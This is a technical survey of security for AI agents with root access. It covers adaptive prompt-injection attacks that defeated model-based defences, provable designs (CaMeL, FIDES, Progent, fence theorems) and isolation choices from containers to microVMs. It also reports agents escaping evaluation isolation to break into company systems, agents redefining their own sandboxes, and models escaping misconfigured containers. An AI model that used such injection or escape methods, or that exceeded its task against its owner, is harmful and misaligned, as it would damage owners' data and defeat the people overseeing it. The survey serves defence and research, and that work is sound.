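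All the attacks followed the same loop, in which the attacker proposed a text, saw how the system responded, kept the most promising attempts and revised them. In one automated version, a language model wrote the revisions and a second model gave feedback on each attempt. In another, the researchers used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to improve the attacking model from one session to the next. They also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. The participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and collectively they beat every challenge. On a subset of cases that allowed a comparison, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the humans, taken together, 100%.

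These rates measure how often a search with feedback eventually finds a working attack, so they do not mean that a single hostile email works nine times out of ten. The attackers also had advantages that a stranger writing to someone's agent would lack, such as seeing the detector's confidence score after each attempt. But anyone can install OpenClaw and rent the same model, so a patient attacker can test attacks on a private copy and send only the text that worked there. More importantly for this argument, all twelve defences rely on a model to resist or recognise the attack. The study is strong evidence that models do not reliably separate instructions from data, but it includes no tests of safeguards that restrict the agent's actions from outside.

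### The Defense Trilemma

A failed defence leaves open the possibility that a better one exists. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove that for one class of defences it does not. The class consists of wrappers, programs that rewrite each prompt before the model sees it. Let f(x) be a score for how badly the model behaves on prompt x, and call the prompt safe if f(x) is below a threshold τ. Let D(x) be the wrapper's rewritten version of x. The theorem states that no wrapper can have all three of these properties:

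- Continuity: similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- Utility preservation: D(x) = x for every safe prompt.
- Completeness: f(D(x)) < τ for every prompt.

It assumes that the score also changes continuously, that some prompts score below the threshold and some above it, and that the space of prompts is connected, meaning it does not fall into separate pieces. (A further technical condition requires that any two distinct prompts have neighbourhoods that do not overlap.)

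For example, suppose the prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, each prompt's score is the number itself, and the threshold is 0.5. The wrapper must leave 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and so on unchanged because they are safe. Since similar prompts get similar rewrites, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged. But 0.5 is not below the threshold, so the wrapper is incomplete. A wrapper that can give similar prompts very different rewrites avoids this problem by leaving every prompt below 0.5 unchanged and turning all others into 0.

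Real prompts are strings of characters, and a filter that blocks some of them outright is not continuous. The basic theorem also guarantees only a very small failure, a prompt that scores exactly τ. To show that some prompts stay above the threshold, Bhatt and colleagues must also assume that the score rises more steeply near the boundary than the wrapper can lower it. They also prove that, for a finite set of prompts, a complete wrapper that preserves safe prompts must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. This is hardly an obstacle for a defence, since a filter can replace every attack with the same harmless message.

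Their experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, illustrates both the theorem and its limits. They mapped 82 kinds of prompt, of which 66 scored above the threshold. A smooth wrapper failed on all three kinds for which the theorem predicted failure. A wrapper that could jump far enough left none of the 66 unsafe. However, it used scores the researchers had already measured, which a real defence would not have for a new attack.

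A computer check of the proofs is good evidence that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but not that real prompts satisfy those assumptions. The paper warns against reading its result as a sign that defence is futile. The result does not cover training, changes to the model's architecture, abrupt filters, checks on the model's output or human review. The paper recommends designing systems so that behaviour at the threshold is harmless, such as a polite refusal. The theorem therefore rules out one way of building a perfect defence, and it supports the argument about agents much less than the broken defences do.

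### Models that keep getting better

Measured resistance to prompt injection has improved, and the second premise might stop being true. OpenAI trains an automated attacker to find new prompt injections, trains its agent to resist them, and repeats the process. This should make attacks harder, which matters a lot to anyone deciding whether to run an agent.

It does not yet provide a guarantee. If a model separates instructions from data only with some probability, some inputs can still defeat it, and *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* points out that an attacker can run an optimiser to find them. OpenAI also notes that its automated attacker improves as the underlying models do, and outside attackers can expect some of the same benefit. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more attacks made agents easier to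 hijack, and warns that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times.

Some researchers expect the weakness to be permanent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by a group from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and other organisations, conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data. Nobody has proved this for every possible model, so the second premise is best read as a well-supported claim about the models people use now.

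### Safeguards the agent can change

The third premise is that a model that has made a bad decision can use root access to disable the safeguards on its machine. The agent's runtime carries out the model's calls, which can include stopping the program that records commands, editing the list of forbidden commands or turning off approval prompts. A safeguard on the same machine works only if the model doesn't tamper with it, but owners install safeguards for when the model misbehaves. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore treats the model as a possible attacker of the safeguards, much as an operating system must cope with a hostile program.

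Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* cites Ariel Fogel of Pillar Security on real cases in which an agent's own output redefined the boundaries of its sandbox. In other cases, a list of pre-approved commands made the attack easier because it already contained the commands the attacker needed. An attacker therefore doesn't have to disable a safeguard that already permits the harmful action.

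Whether an agent's account is root matters less than what the account can change. Root lets an agent stop a recording program that runs under another account, which an ordinary account does not. But OpenClaw does not normally need root to edit its own settings, and even an agent with root on a laptop cannot override a bank's requirement that the owner confirm each payment on her phone.

An agent with root access only inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one, is the clearest exception to the premise. The agent can change everything inside the virtual machine, but it cannot change the boundary or reach the owner's other files unless the boundary fails. The argument then applies only to what the virtual machine contains and can connect to, which may be very little.

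### "People can be deceived too"

Companies give employees access to money and confidential files even though a good liar can fool any of them. OpenAI makes this comparison by likening prompt injection to scams, and it hopes users will one day trust an agent as they would "a highly competent, security-aware colleague". The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects that the comparison shifts responsibility to users, because companies can train people to recognise scams, but a technical fix for prompt injection is OpenAI's job.

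That objection is about blame, but for security the differences between an employee and an agent matter more. Unlike a fraudster targeting an accountant, an attacker can first practise on a thousand identical copies of the agent, and a text that works on one copy may work on many others. Companies also do not rely on the accountant's judgement alone. A second person approves large payments, and the accountant usually cannot delete the records. If a company gave one employee every password and the power to switch off every control, the same argument would apply to that employee. The comparison gives reason to think people can live with deceivable agents if they limit them as they limit staff, but it does not show that an agent with root access is secure.

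### "Nothing has zero risk"

Someone might also reply that if "some chance" of success makes a system insecure, then every system is insecure, since an attacker could guess the right password on the first try. The argument would then be worthless, because it would count a bank's encryption as insecure along with OpenClaw.

The two chances differ greatly. A random 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so an attacker who made a billion guesses a second for a year would have about 1 chance in 10²² of finding it. If one hostile email in 200 worked on an agent, and each attempt were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 139 emails.

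Skill can also raise an attacker's chance of success much further against an agent than against a cipher. Unless the cipher has a flaw, the attacker can only guess the key, because it is random. With an agent, the attacker chooses the text, and searching for better text can raise the success rate from around 1% to above 95%, as it did in the tests of defences that add prompt text. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence can rest on the amount of computing an attack needs, but they distinguish the difficulty of breaking a cipher from that of an attack that takes a few days of computing on ordinary hardware. With this distinction, the argument no longer implies that every system is insecure, but its phrase "some chance" has to mean a chance that a determined attacker can make large with feasible effort.

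### An argument that needs no attacker

An agent may also exceed its task without an outsider's involvement, by misunderstanding its instructions or taking an unauthorized step. If it has root access and no outside boundary, these actions take effect, and nobody can guarantee that the owner's files will survive them. This argument applies even to an agent that reads only what its owner types, which the first argument does not cover.

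As with the deleted family photographs, this counts as insecurity only if the policy covers more than access by outsiders. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* uses the broader kind of policy, under which a prohibited action is a violation whether it results from manipulation, error or misaligned objectives (aims that differ from those people intended the model to have). A prohibited action that a safeguard blocks in time is not a violation. An owner who cares about her photographs has good reason to prefer this policy, since she loses them whatever caused the deletion.

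The group describes an incident in which agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations got around their isolation through shared infrastructure and broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had reduced the models' own safeguards for those evaluations, so the incident is weak evidence of how often an ordinary agent would do this, but it shows that an agent can get past a boundary without instructions from an outsider.

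This argument is weaker than the first for rare mistakes, because no attacker is searching for the input that causes them. A mistake that an agent makes once in a million tasks will probably stay that rare. The same reasoning does not hold when an agent looks for a way around an obstacle, because the agent is then doing the searching itself.

### The conclusion that survives

Nobody can currently guarantee that an outsider will not use an agent's authority if outsiders can write some of what the agent reads, the model alone decides which actions to take, and the agent can change or get around every safeguard that might stop those actions. Under these conditions, the results against adaptive attackers make it likely that a skilled attacker with time to rehearse would succeed. If a policy forbids losses from any cause, nobody can guarantee that none will occur, even without outsiders.

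"No agent with root access is secure" claims more than this. It is false for an agent with root on an otherwise empty virtual machine, if the policy protects only the owner's files elsewhere and the machine's boundary holds. It also extends a fact about current models to all future ones. The narrower claim still covers many agents, including any OpenClaw agent that opens a web page under the default configuration, which runs commands on the host without approval and with the sandbox off.

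## Agent designs with proven guarantees, and what they give up

An agent is vulnerable to any outsider's text if its model alone decides which actions to take. Several research groups have built agents without this weakness by assuming that outsiders can fool the model and putting an ordinary program between the model and its tools. The program applies fixed rules, which a persuasive email cannot change. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, identify this as the reference monitor of the 1970s, applied to an agent's tool calls.

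In CaMeL and FIDES, the program bases its decisions on the origin of each piece of data, and in Progent it uses a list of permitted calls. The program can't base them on the meaning of a text, because judging meaning would take another model. The basis for these decisions largely determines what each design can guarantee and which tasks it has to refuse.

### CaMeL: plan first, read later

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented CaMeL in 2025. It builds on Willison's "dual LLM" pattern, in which one model plans without reading any outside text and a second model, which has no tools, reads that text. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the design with an agent whose owner wants it to find Bob's email address in a team's chat channel and send him the message "Meeting at 3pm".

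1. The planning model sees only the owner's request and writes a short program: read the channel, extract Bob's address, send the message. No outside text has reached the agent yet.
2. An interpreter, the component that runs the program, fetches the messages and gives them to the quarantined model. This model can return only an email address, and its answer goes into a variable, not back to the planning model.
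3. The interpreter labels the address with its source and with the people who may read it. CaMeL's developers call these labels capabilities.
4. Before sending, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that sees the tool, its arguments and their labels and then allows or denies the call.

Suppose a stranger, Eve, posts an instruction in the channel to send her the owner's files. The quarantined model may be misled, but the plan has no step that sends files. Eve could instead post that Bob's address has changed to hers. The plan stays the same, but the message now goes to Eve. CaMeL needs labels to prevent this. *The LLMbda Calculus*, a formal treatment from 2026, works through a similar case, in which the "untrusted" label follows an address from an email through the quarantined model to the policy check. A policy that requires a trusted recipient then stops the call.

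The policy also stops the call if the address is Bob's, because the label records where the address came from, not whether it is correct. The owner can keep Bob's address in a trusted address book, approve the call personally, or relax the policy and accept that anyone in the channel can redirect the message.

Most published results for such designs come from AgentDojo, a benchmark with tasks in banking, Slack messaging, travel booking and office work. The attacker hides instructions in the data that the agent's tools return. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, and no attack within its threat model succeeded. An undefended agent completed 84%. CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as many tokens. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss of usefulness comparatively modest, which is accurate for these tasks.

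The 77% also implies that most AgentDojo tasks can be planned in advance. A task like "Do whatever Alice's email asks" cannot, because the steps are in the email, which the planning model never sees.

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, observes that CaMeL's developers argue for its security from the design but do not prove it. Dongol also models a leak that labels on data do not catch. Suppose a plan has the quarantined model answer a question about an email, then sends the email's author a 1 or a 0 depending on the answer. Both numbers are public constants, so either message passes the check. But if the quarantined model can also see the owner's private notes, a hostile email can make the answer depend on them, and its author learns something about the notes from the number. To close this leak, CaMeL's developers designed a strict mode that also labels values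 with the conditions that led to them, but Dongol's proofs do not cover that mode.

The interpreter has to be correct too. CaMeL's plans are written in a restricted subset of Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that even a restricted subset keeps some of Python's problematic features, and recommends a language built for the purpose.

CaMeL checks each call against its policies individually, as the call happens. A security team might require approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. If a plan lacks the approval step, CaMeL detects the problem only when the plan reaches the disconnection, perhaps after a long investigation. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore check the plan before it runs. They translate it into a finite set of states and use a model checker, a program that examines every path through those states, to look for one that breaks a rule. If the checker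 finds one, the planning model receives a description of it and revises the plan. The translation assumes every loop can stop after any number of rounds, so the checker sometimes rejects a safe plan.

### FIDES: labels without a fixed plan

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) presents FIDES, which lets the planning model choose its steps as it goes. Each piece of data has an integrity label (trusted or untrusted) and a confidentiality label (who may read it). Combined data takes the stricter label. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dan may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

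FIDES can enforce two policies before each tool call. The first allows a call with serious consequences only if the decision to make it is based on trusted data. The second allows a call that sends information only if every recipient is permitted to read that information.

On its own, the first policy would leave the agent unable to act once it opened a web page, because everything the model wrote afterwards would count as untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted results in variables. The planning model receives a variable's name and can pass it on without reading the contents. To send a colleague a summary of three emails, the planning model has a quarantined model write the summary into a second variable, then sends that.

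The planning model can also send the quarantined model a yes-or-no question. A hostile page can then influence the planning model by at most one bit, which a policy may allow. That bit can still cause harm if the question is whether to pay an invoice.

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. Practical attacks succeeded without the policy checks, so hiding data in variables is not enough by itself. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. Its extra mechanisms reduced usefulness by 6.3% when the checks were off.

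The formal guarantee is weaker than noninterference. It covers secret data that the agent passes on directly, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of calls. Costa and colleagues chose the weaker property because full noninterference would, in effect, forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had used a tool that might read a secret.

### Progent: permissions that only shrink

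*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) restricts an agent's tool calls instead of labelling the data. A Progent policy is a list of rules, each naming a tool and setting conditions on its arguments, such as "Slack messages may go only to alice". Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

In their main example, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice, a task CaMeL could not plan for. A language model uses the user's request to write a first policy that allows only a search for that email. The list asks the agent to post a summary of recent emails on Slack, so the model proposes a wider policy. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and the model may then propose a rule that permits the forwarding.

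Progent can't tell an honest widening from a hostile one, but it can detect that a policy has widened. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that P′ allows nothing that P did not. A solver, a program that settles logical formulas of this kind, checks the condition. Any other change needs approval. The agent's permissions can therefore only shrink between approvals, a property that Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

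The proof is short because Progent enforces the condition at every update. But the guarantee does not ensure that the first policy was right or that the approver chose wisely. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) stresses that the guarantee depends on these choices and calls writing policies by hand error-prone. Progent also does not address attacks on the text of an answer, or attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as persuading a shopping agent to prefer the attacker's product.

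Shi and colleagues report that Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another, ASB. In these tests, they had the approver accept every widening of a policy, to imitate a careless user. Monotonic confinement therefore gave no protection, and the low rates show how well the language model wrote and revised the policies. The first policy alone, without revisions, cut the rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%.

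### What the benchmark figures leave out

A gate can enforce only the rules someone has written down. *NOMOS* (2026) uses the AgentDojo benchmark to test gates compiled from written policies. On the banking tasks, attacks succeeded against the two undefended models in 46.5% and 44.1% of cases, and the gate reduced the measured rate to zero. That measure excludes payments diverted to known payees, which hostile instructions still caused with the gate in place. In a travel task, one agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named in the request, which the written policy did not forbid.

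These figures also come from fixed attacks, which had made twelve other defences look stronger than they were before Nasr and colleagues broke them. Progent's developers had tried some adaptive attacks on it, and Narisetty and colleagues tested it independently, using AgentDojo and Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download. Averaged over three runs, Progent reduced attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack written by hand to get around Progent succeeded in 2.6% of cases.

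The test covers one weak model and one attack template, with no attack optimised using access to the model's internals. The adaptive attack may have scored lower because its template was poor, so the lower figure doesn't mean that attackers do worse when they adapt. Narisetty and colleagues claim only that the result is consistent with fixed rules being a harder target than detectors. There is good reason to expect this, because rewording an email doesn't stop a rule about recipients from applying. But nobody has yet tested these designs as thoroughly as Nasr and colleagues tested the other defences.

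### Security relative to an agent that never obeys outsiders

A proof could cover attacks that nobody has tried, but it needs a definition of security that a useful agent can meet. Noninterference would forbid an assistant from answering meeting requests with its owner's free times, because this reveals private information to strangers, even though the disclosure is intended. Dongol instead compares the agent with a reference agent. Both follow the same plan under the same monitor and start with the same memory, but the reference agent's model never follows instructions in untrusted text.

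Let s₁ and s₂ be two possible values of the owner's private data. An attacker can tell them apart if some text from the attacker makes the agent behave visibly differently depending on which value is true. The real agent is relatively secure if, whenever an attacker can tell s₁ from s₂ in the real agent, some text would also let the attacker tell them apart in the reference agent.

By this definition, sending the calendar in response to an injected instruction is not a leak, because a genuine meeting request would have obtained the same calendar. If the assistant also holds a password reset code and an injection makes it add the code to its reply, that is a leak, because the reference agent never sends the code.

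The definition can be too weak. Suppose the plan lets a stranger guess a secret number and replies "right" or "wrong". Guessing one of any two numbers tells them apart, so an injection that reveals the whole number still counts as relatively secure. Dongol's stricter version rejects this case because it does not allow the attacker's text for the reference agent to depend on the secret.

### The leaky and the fenced summariser

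Alice asks her agent to summarise an email. The plan is to look up her account number, read the email and show her a summary. The agent also has a tool for fetching web pages, which the plan doesn't use. The email is from an attacker and contains an instruction to fetch an address on the attacker's site with the account number at the end. If the model follows the instruction, the attacker can read the number in the site's log. The reference agent fetches nothing whatever the email contains, so the real agent is not relatively secure.

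In the fenced version, the monitor withdraws the fetch tool at the moment the agent reads the email. The model can still attempt the call, but the monitor denies it and the attacker sees nothing. Dongol's fence theorem generalises this to every plan, whichever texts the model takes for instructions, on these conditions:

- The monitor withdraws every tool an injection can call no later than the first untrusted read, and never grants it back.
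- Each injection causes a single tool call and not a whole program.
- The model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance, so its timing does not depend on a secret or on the monitor's answers.
- The attacker sees the contents and order of the agent's messages, but not their timing or any refusals.
- The run ends. For agents that run indefinitely, the model must not go on obeying injections for ever.

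The theorem also assumes that the model can't alter the plan and reaches tools and untrusted text only through the monitor. The proof is then fairly intuitive. The monitor silently refuses every injected call, so the attacker sees only what the reference agent would have shown. The proof checker Isabelle has verified the whole theory, which is about 31,600 lines long.

A fence also blocks legitimate uses of the tools it withdraws. If the task is to read an email and reply to it, a fence around the sending tool makes the task impossible. Relative security does not measure this loss, because the reference agent has the same monitor and loses the tool too. Usefulness therefore needs a separate test, as it does for the agent that refuses every request.

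### Why the fence comes before the first untrusted read

A plan can also withdraw a tool in a step of its own, which Dongol calls a lock. Suppose the agent has a tool for sending messages, and the plan reads an untrusted email and a secret. The position of the lock determines what an injected call could still send:

| Order of steps | What an injection can send |
|---|---|
| Email, secret, lock | The secret |
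| Email, lock, secret | Anything the agent remembers from earlier sessions |
| Lock, email, secret | Nothing |

Dongol took the idea of relative security from research on processors that can leak data when they run instructions ahead of time. In that setting, a barrier just before the leaking instruction is enough, because the instruction is already part of the program. With an agent, the injection adds the leaking call, and the model may make that call at any moment after reading the injection.

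An agent that handles one email after another has to get its sending tool back at some point. If the monitor returns the tool in the same session, the previous email is still in the model's context, and the model may then follow instructions in it. The monitor should therefore return the tool only when the agent starts a fresh session.

### Approving a tool and approving a call

Approval lets an agent keep using a tool after it has read untrusted text. In one of Dongol's examples, the agent reads an email, Alice approves a reply, and the agent sends it. If her approval means "the agent may send one message" and the email is hostile, the model can obey the email just after she approves and send her private data instead. That message also uses up the approval, so the reply Alice approved never goes out.

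If she approves the exact recipient and text, the monitor denies any other message, so the attacker receives only what she approved. A small timing leak remains. If the private data is identical to the approved reply, the injected call passes the check and the reply arrives one step early, which an attacker who can measure time can detect.

### What the fence theorem does not cover

Dongol's results do not apply to agents whose model chooses every call, because these agents have no plan made before the model reads untrusted text, and so no reference agent to compare them with. General shell agents such as OpenClaw work this way. In the search for the electricity bill, for example, the model read the list of files before it decided which one to open.

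Dongol also leaves out injections that make an agent act without leaking anything, so the theorem doesn't rule out a hostile email getting the family photographs deleted. It also excludes tools whose reply depends on the call, such as a search engine run by the attacker.

### Why a free-form shell resists such proofs

The designs above work best with narrow tools. A rule for a payment tool can limit the recipient and the amount because they are separate arguments. A shell tool has a single argument, a line of text that can start any program on the machine. Progent could allow one exact command, such as listing one folder, but a rule letting the agent run any script it writes allows everything a script can do.

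Labels work no better for an agent with a shell. FIDES has to treat a tool's result as if it depended on everything the tool can read, and it labels the result and everything the tool can write to on that basis. A shell can read and write nearly all of the owner's files, so if one file came from a stranger, a single command would cause all the others to be labelled untrusted. A developer could give FIDES a more precise description of each command, but that requires knowing what the command does.

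Rice's theorem, from 1951, rules out a general method for supplying this knowledge. It states that no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Suppose a checker could decide whether any given program ever deletes a photograph. If we added a last line that deletes a photograph to a program that never touches photographs, the new program would delete one if and only if the original finishes. The checker could therefore predict whether any such program finishes, which is impossible for the same reason as in Harrison and colleagues' proof.

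The theorem strictly concerns computers with unlimited memory, but a real computer has too many possible states to examine them all. People can still prove properties of particular programs, and a checker can reject whatever it cannot prove harmless. CaMeL's restricted language excludes constructs such as open-ended loops, which keeps its plans simple enough to analyse. A checker that rejected every shell script it could not prove harmless would block a lot of legitimate work.

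Rice's theorem limits what can be predicted about a program's behaviour, but an operating system can still enforce rules while the program runs. For example, it can block a network connection when a program attempts one, without having predicted the attempt. For an agent with a free-form shell, guarantees about the boundary around the shell are therefore more promising than guarantees about the commands typed into it.

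### OpenClaw's formal models

Parts of a shell agent's surroundings are simple enough to verify. OpenClaw's developers have modelled some of them in TLA+, a language for describing a system as a set of states and the steps between them. A companion program, TLC, explores the states of a finite model and looks for one that breaks a stated rule. According to OpenClaw's *Formal verification (security models)*, the models cover claims such as these:

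- A password or token keeps unauthenticated attackers out of a gateway that accepts connections from other machines.
- Running a command on a connected device requires an entry on a list of permitted commands and, if the owner has switched approvals on, a live approval that nobody can reuse.
- In a group chat where the agent should respond only when someone mentions it, an unauthorised control command can't get around that restriction.
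- Private messages from different people stay in separate sessions unless the configuration joins them.

Many claims also have a negative model, which contains a realistic bug on purpose and should fail verification. In one, the program checks the limit on pending requests from unknown senders and records each request in a separate step, so two requests that arrive together can both pass the check. A negative model that fails as expected is good evidence that verification can detect this kind of mistake.

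The developers write that the models are "not a proof that OpenClaw is secure in all respects" and do not verify the program's actual code, which may drift from the models. seL4's proofs, by contrast, cover the C code itself. The OpenClaw results hold only for the states that TLC explores and only if the owner has configured OpenClaw correctly. None of the listed claims covers how the language model responds to hostile text.

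Outsiders cannot currently check the results either. OpenClaw says that the repository with the models "is not publicly reachable" and gives no instructions for reproducing the results. In an earlier version of the page, OpenClaw had already reported that GitHub could not find the repository. It also said then that the agent keeps private conversations apart by default, whereas the current version says that all of a single owner's private messages share one session by default. Without the models, outsiders cannot tell whether the software changed, the model changed or someone corrected the description.

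### Rules that remove one dangerous capability

Owners who can't get a proof can follow a rule of thumb from *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), which warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker who can plant text for an agent with all three may be able to steal the data. Dongol's summariser, for example, is secure with only the inbox or only the fetch tool, but leaks with both.

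Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this idea. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes state or communicates externally.

Under Meta's rule, an agent that needs all three properties should not run autonomously and must have human approval or another reliable check. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's. An agent that has private files and reads outside text but cannot send anything out avoids Willison's lethal trifecta, but a hostile page could still make it delete the files, which Meta's rule counts as a change of state.

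An agent with root access on its owner's everyday machine normally has all three properties. Under Meta's rule, it has to give one of them up:

| Property given up | What the agent keeps | What the owner loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy inputs | The shell, the owner's files and accounts | Web browsing, mail from strangers, software with unreviewed documentation |
| Private data and sensitive systems | The shell, the internet | Help with the owner's own files, mail and accounts |
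| Changes and external communication | Reading and answering questions | Nearly everything that root access is for |

Meta's closest example is a coding agent that runs programs across a company's internal systems. The agent gives up untrustworthy inputs, so the company filters everything the agent reads according to who wrote it. A company that knows who wrote its code can do this, but a private owner who wants help with incoming mail cannot.

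An agent may also change its combination during a session. Meta describes one that starts with internet access and no private data, then permanently loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. This order is like applying a lock after the untrusted email but before the secret. Dongol found that this order exposes what the agent remembers from earlier sessions, so Meta's version is sound only if the agent starts with no private data in memory. Hostile text from the internet may still be in the agent's context when it reaches the internal systems, so the agent should not be able to change anything there.

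A root agent loses the least by giving up private data, because it keeps the shell and the internet. It is then much like the agent on a freshly rented virtual machine. Meta writes that an injection would then have no meaningful impact, which is too strong, because the attacker could still use the machine to attack other people.

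## How far isolation limits an agent with root access

Isolation means running an agent where a boundary outside its control limits what it can reach, as with the agent on a freshly rented virtual machine. How much protection isolation gives depends on what enforces the boundary, what the owner puts inside it and what the owner lets through it.

### Isolation and detection

Isolation limits what a harmful action can reach if detection fails to recognise and stop it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides the risk of an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do. A good detector reduces the likelihood. The possible damage, called the blast radius, grows with every file, account or permission that an owner gives the agent.

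Some detectors are good, such as the "auto mode" in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which a second model approves or blocks commands. Willison relays Anthropic's results from August 2026, in which auto mode would have blocked 89% of dangerous commands in one test, and none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded in another. Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger described an attack on auto mode that he says works 80% of the time. In a few runs, the agent noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the agent's attempt. Rehberger and Willison both advise running unattended agents in a sandbox with a restricted network.

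Other harmful actions show almost no signs that a detector could recognise. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee a prompt that looked like routine work, and the employee ran it in Claude Code. The prompt included a step that sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and the agent carried it out in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, a model that compares the agent's actions with the user's wishes would find no conflict. Anthropic concludes that only the environment could have prevented the loss, by keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach or blocking the connection. Both measures work equally well whether the cause is an attacker, a careless user or a mistake by the agent.

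### Five places to run an agent

The table lists five places to run an agent, roughly from least to most separated from the owner. Each boundary holds only if the components in the third column have no flaw that the agent can exploit.

| Where the agent runs | What root there can do | What has to be flawless | Cost in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's account | Change the whole machine, read every file, use every open login | No boundary exists | None |
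| A separate account on the same machine | The same, because root ignores file permissions | The operating system's kernel and permission settings, and the agent must not have root | Sharing files and setting up separate logins |
| A container | Change everything in the container | The host's kernel, which the container shares, and the container's settings | Careful configuration |
| A virtual machine or microVM | Change everything in the virtual machine, including its kernel | The hypervisor and the simulated devices | Memory, start-up time, less visibility for security software |
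| A separate computer | Change everything on that computer | The network's limits and the defences of the machines it can reach | A second machine, and moving files to and from it |

An owner who keeps the agent in the everyday account can still add a lightweight sandbox. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* describes one that uses operating system features to limit which folders a program can open and which sites it can contact, with almost no loss of speed. A similar sandbox in Claude Code reduced permission requests by 84%, because the agent could work freely inside it. But a process outside that sandbox decides for each command whether to apply it, so a persuasive injection or a tired user's approval can still let a command run unsandboxed.

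A separate account protects the owner's files only while the agent lacks root, so granting root to let the agent install system software removes that protection. The account also needs its own logins. For an agent that a company's staff share, OpenClaw recommends a dedicated browser profile and warns against signing in to personal Apple or Google accounts or a personal password manager. The same advice makes sense for every row of the table, since an agent logged in to the owner's mailbox can empty it as easily from a separate computer as from the owner's laptop.

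A container gives the programs inside it their own view of files, running programs and network connections. Their requests to the operating system still go to the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel could let a program escape. The container's settings matter as much as the kernel. Anthropic's hardened example runs the agent without root, removes special privileges, makes the system files read-only and cuts off the network. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) found that capable models can sometimes break out of weak or misconfigured containers. They introduced the weaknesses deliberately, so their success rates don't estimate the risk of escape from a well-maintained container. They still advise developers to treat plain Docker containers as insufficient by default, and cite NCSC guidance that a hypervisor should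 be the minimum, with a container inside it.

gVisor, an open-source program, strengthens a container by handling most of these requests itself instead of passing them to the host's kernel. An attacker then has to defeat gVisor first. By Anthropic's estimates, pure calculation runs at full speed, simple requests take about twice as long, and work that constantly opens and closes files can be 10 to 200 times slower. OpenClaw runs under gVisor, as Perot and Chen (2026), in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, confirm by setting up OpenClaw and two other agents in a sandbox each.

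A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who takes over that kernel still controls only the virtual machine. The boundary consists of the hypervisor, which divides the real hardware between virtual machines, and the software that simulates their devices. A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine with fewer simulated devices to attack. One implementation, Firecracker, can start in under an eighth of a second. Anthropic cautions that virtual machines are not automatically more secure than gVisor, because hypervisors have flaws too. A proof like seL4's would reduce this worry, though only for the components it covered.

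This placement lets an agent have root without having power over the owner's machine. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes Docker Sandboxes, a product that runs each coding agent in its own microVM and deliberately gives it administrator rights there. The agent needs those rights to install software, and the protection comes from the hypervisor. The slowdown can be small. In Docker's *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* (2026), building a website took 1 minute 45 seconds on the laptop itself and 1 minute 29 seconds in the microVM, a difference within the normal variation between runs. One build on a vendor's blog is weak evidence, but it suggests that speed is not the main objection to microVMs for sessions that last hours.

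Anthropic ran into other problems with isolation in Claude Cowork, an agent for office work on a desktop computer. At first the whole agent ran inside a virtual machine, and any failure during start-up made the product unusable. Anthropic then moved the agent loop out of the virtual machine and left only code execution inside. Isolation can also make detection worse. Companies complained that their security software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can now retrieve logs afterwards, but Anthropic admits that this is not the same as live monitoring.

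A separate computer shares neither a kernel nor a hypervisor with the owner's machine. The two may still share a home network, and the agent could then access any storage device open to every computer on that network. A rented server costs less than a new computer but is usually a virtual machine, so its isolation depends on the provider's hypervisor.

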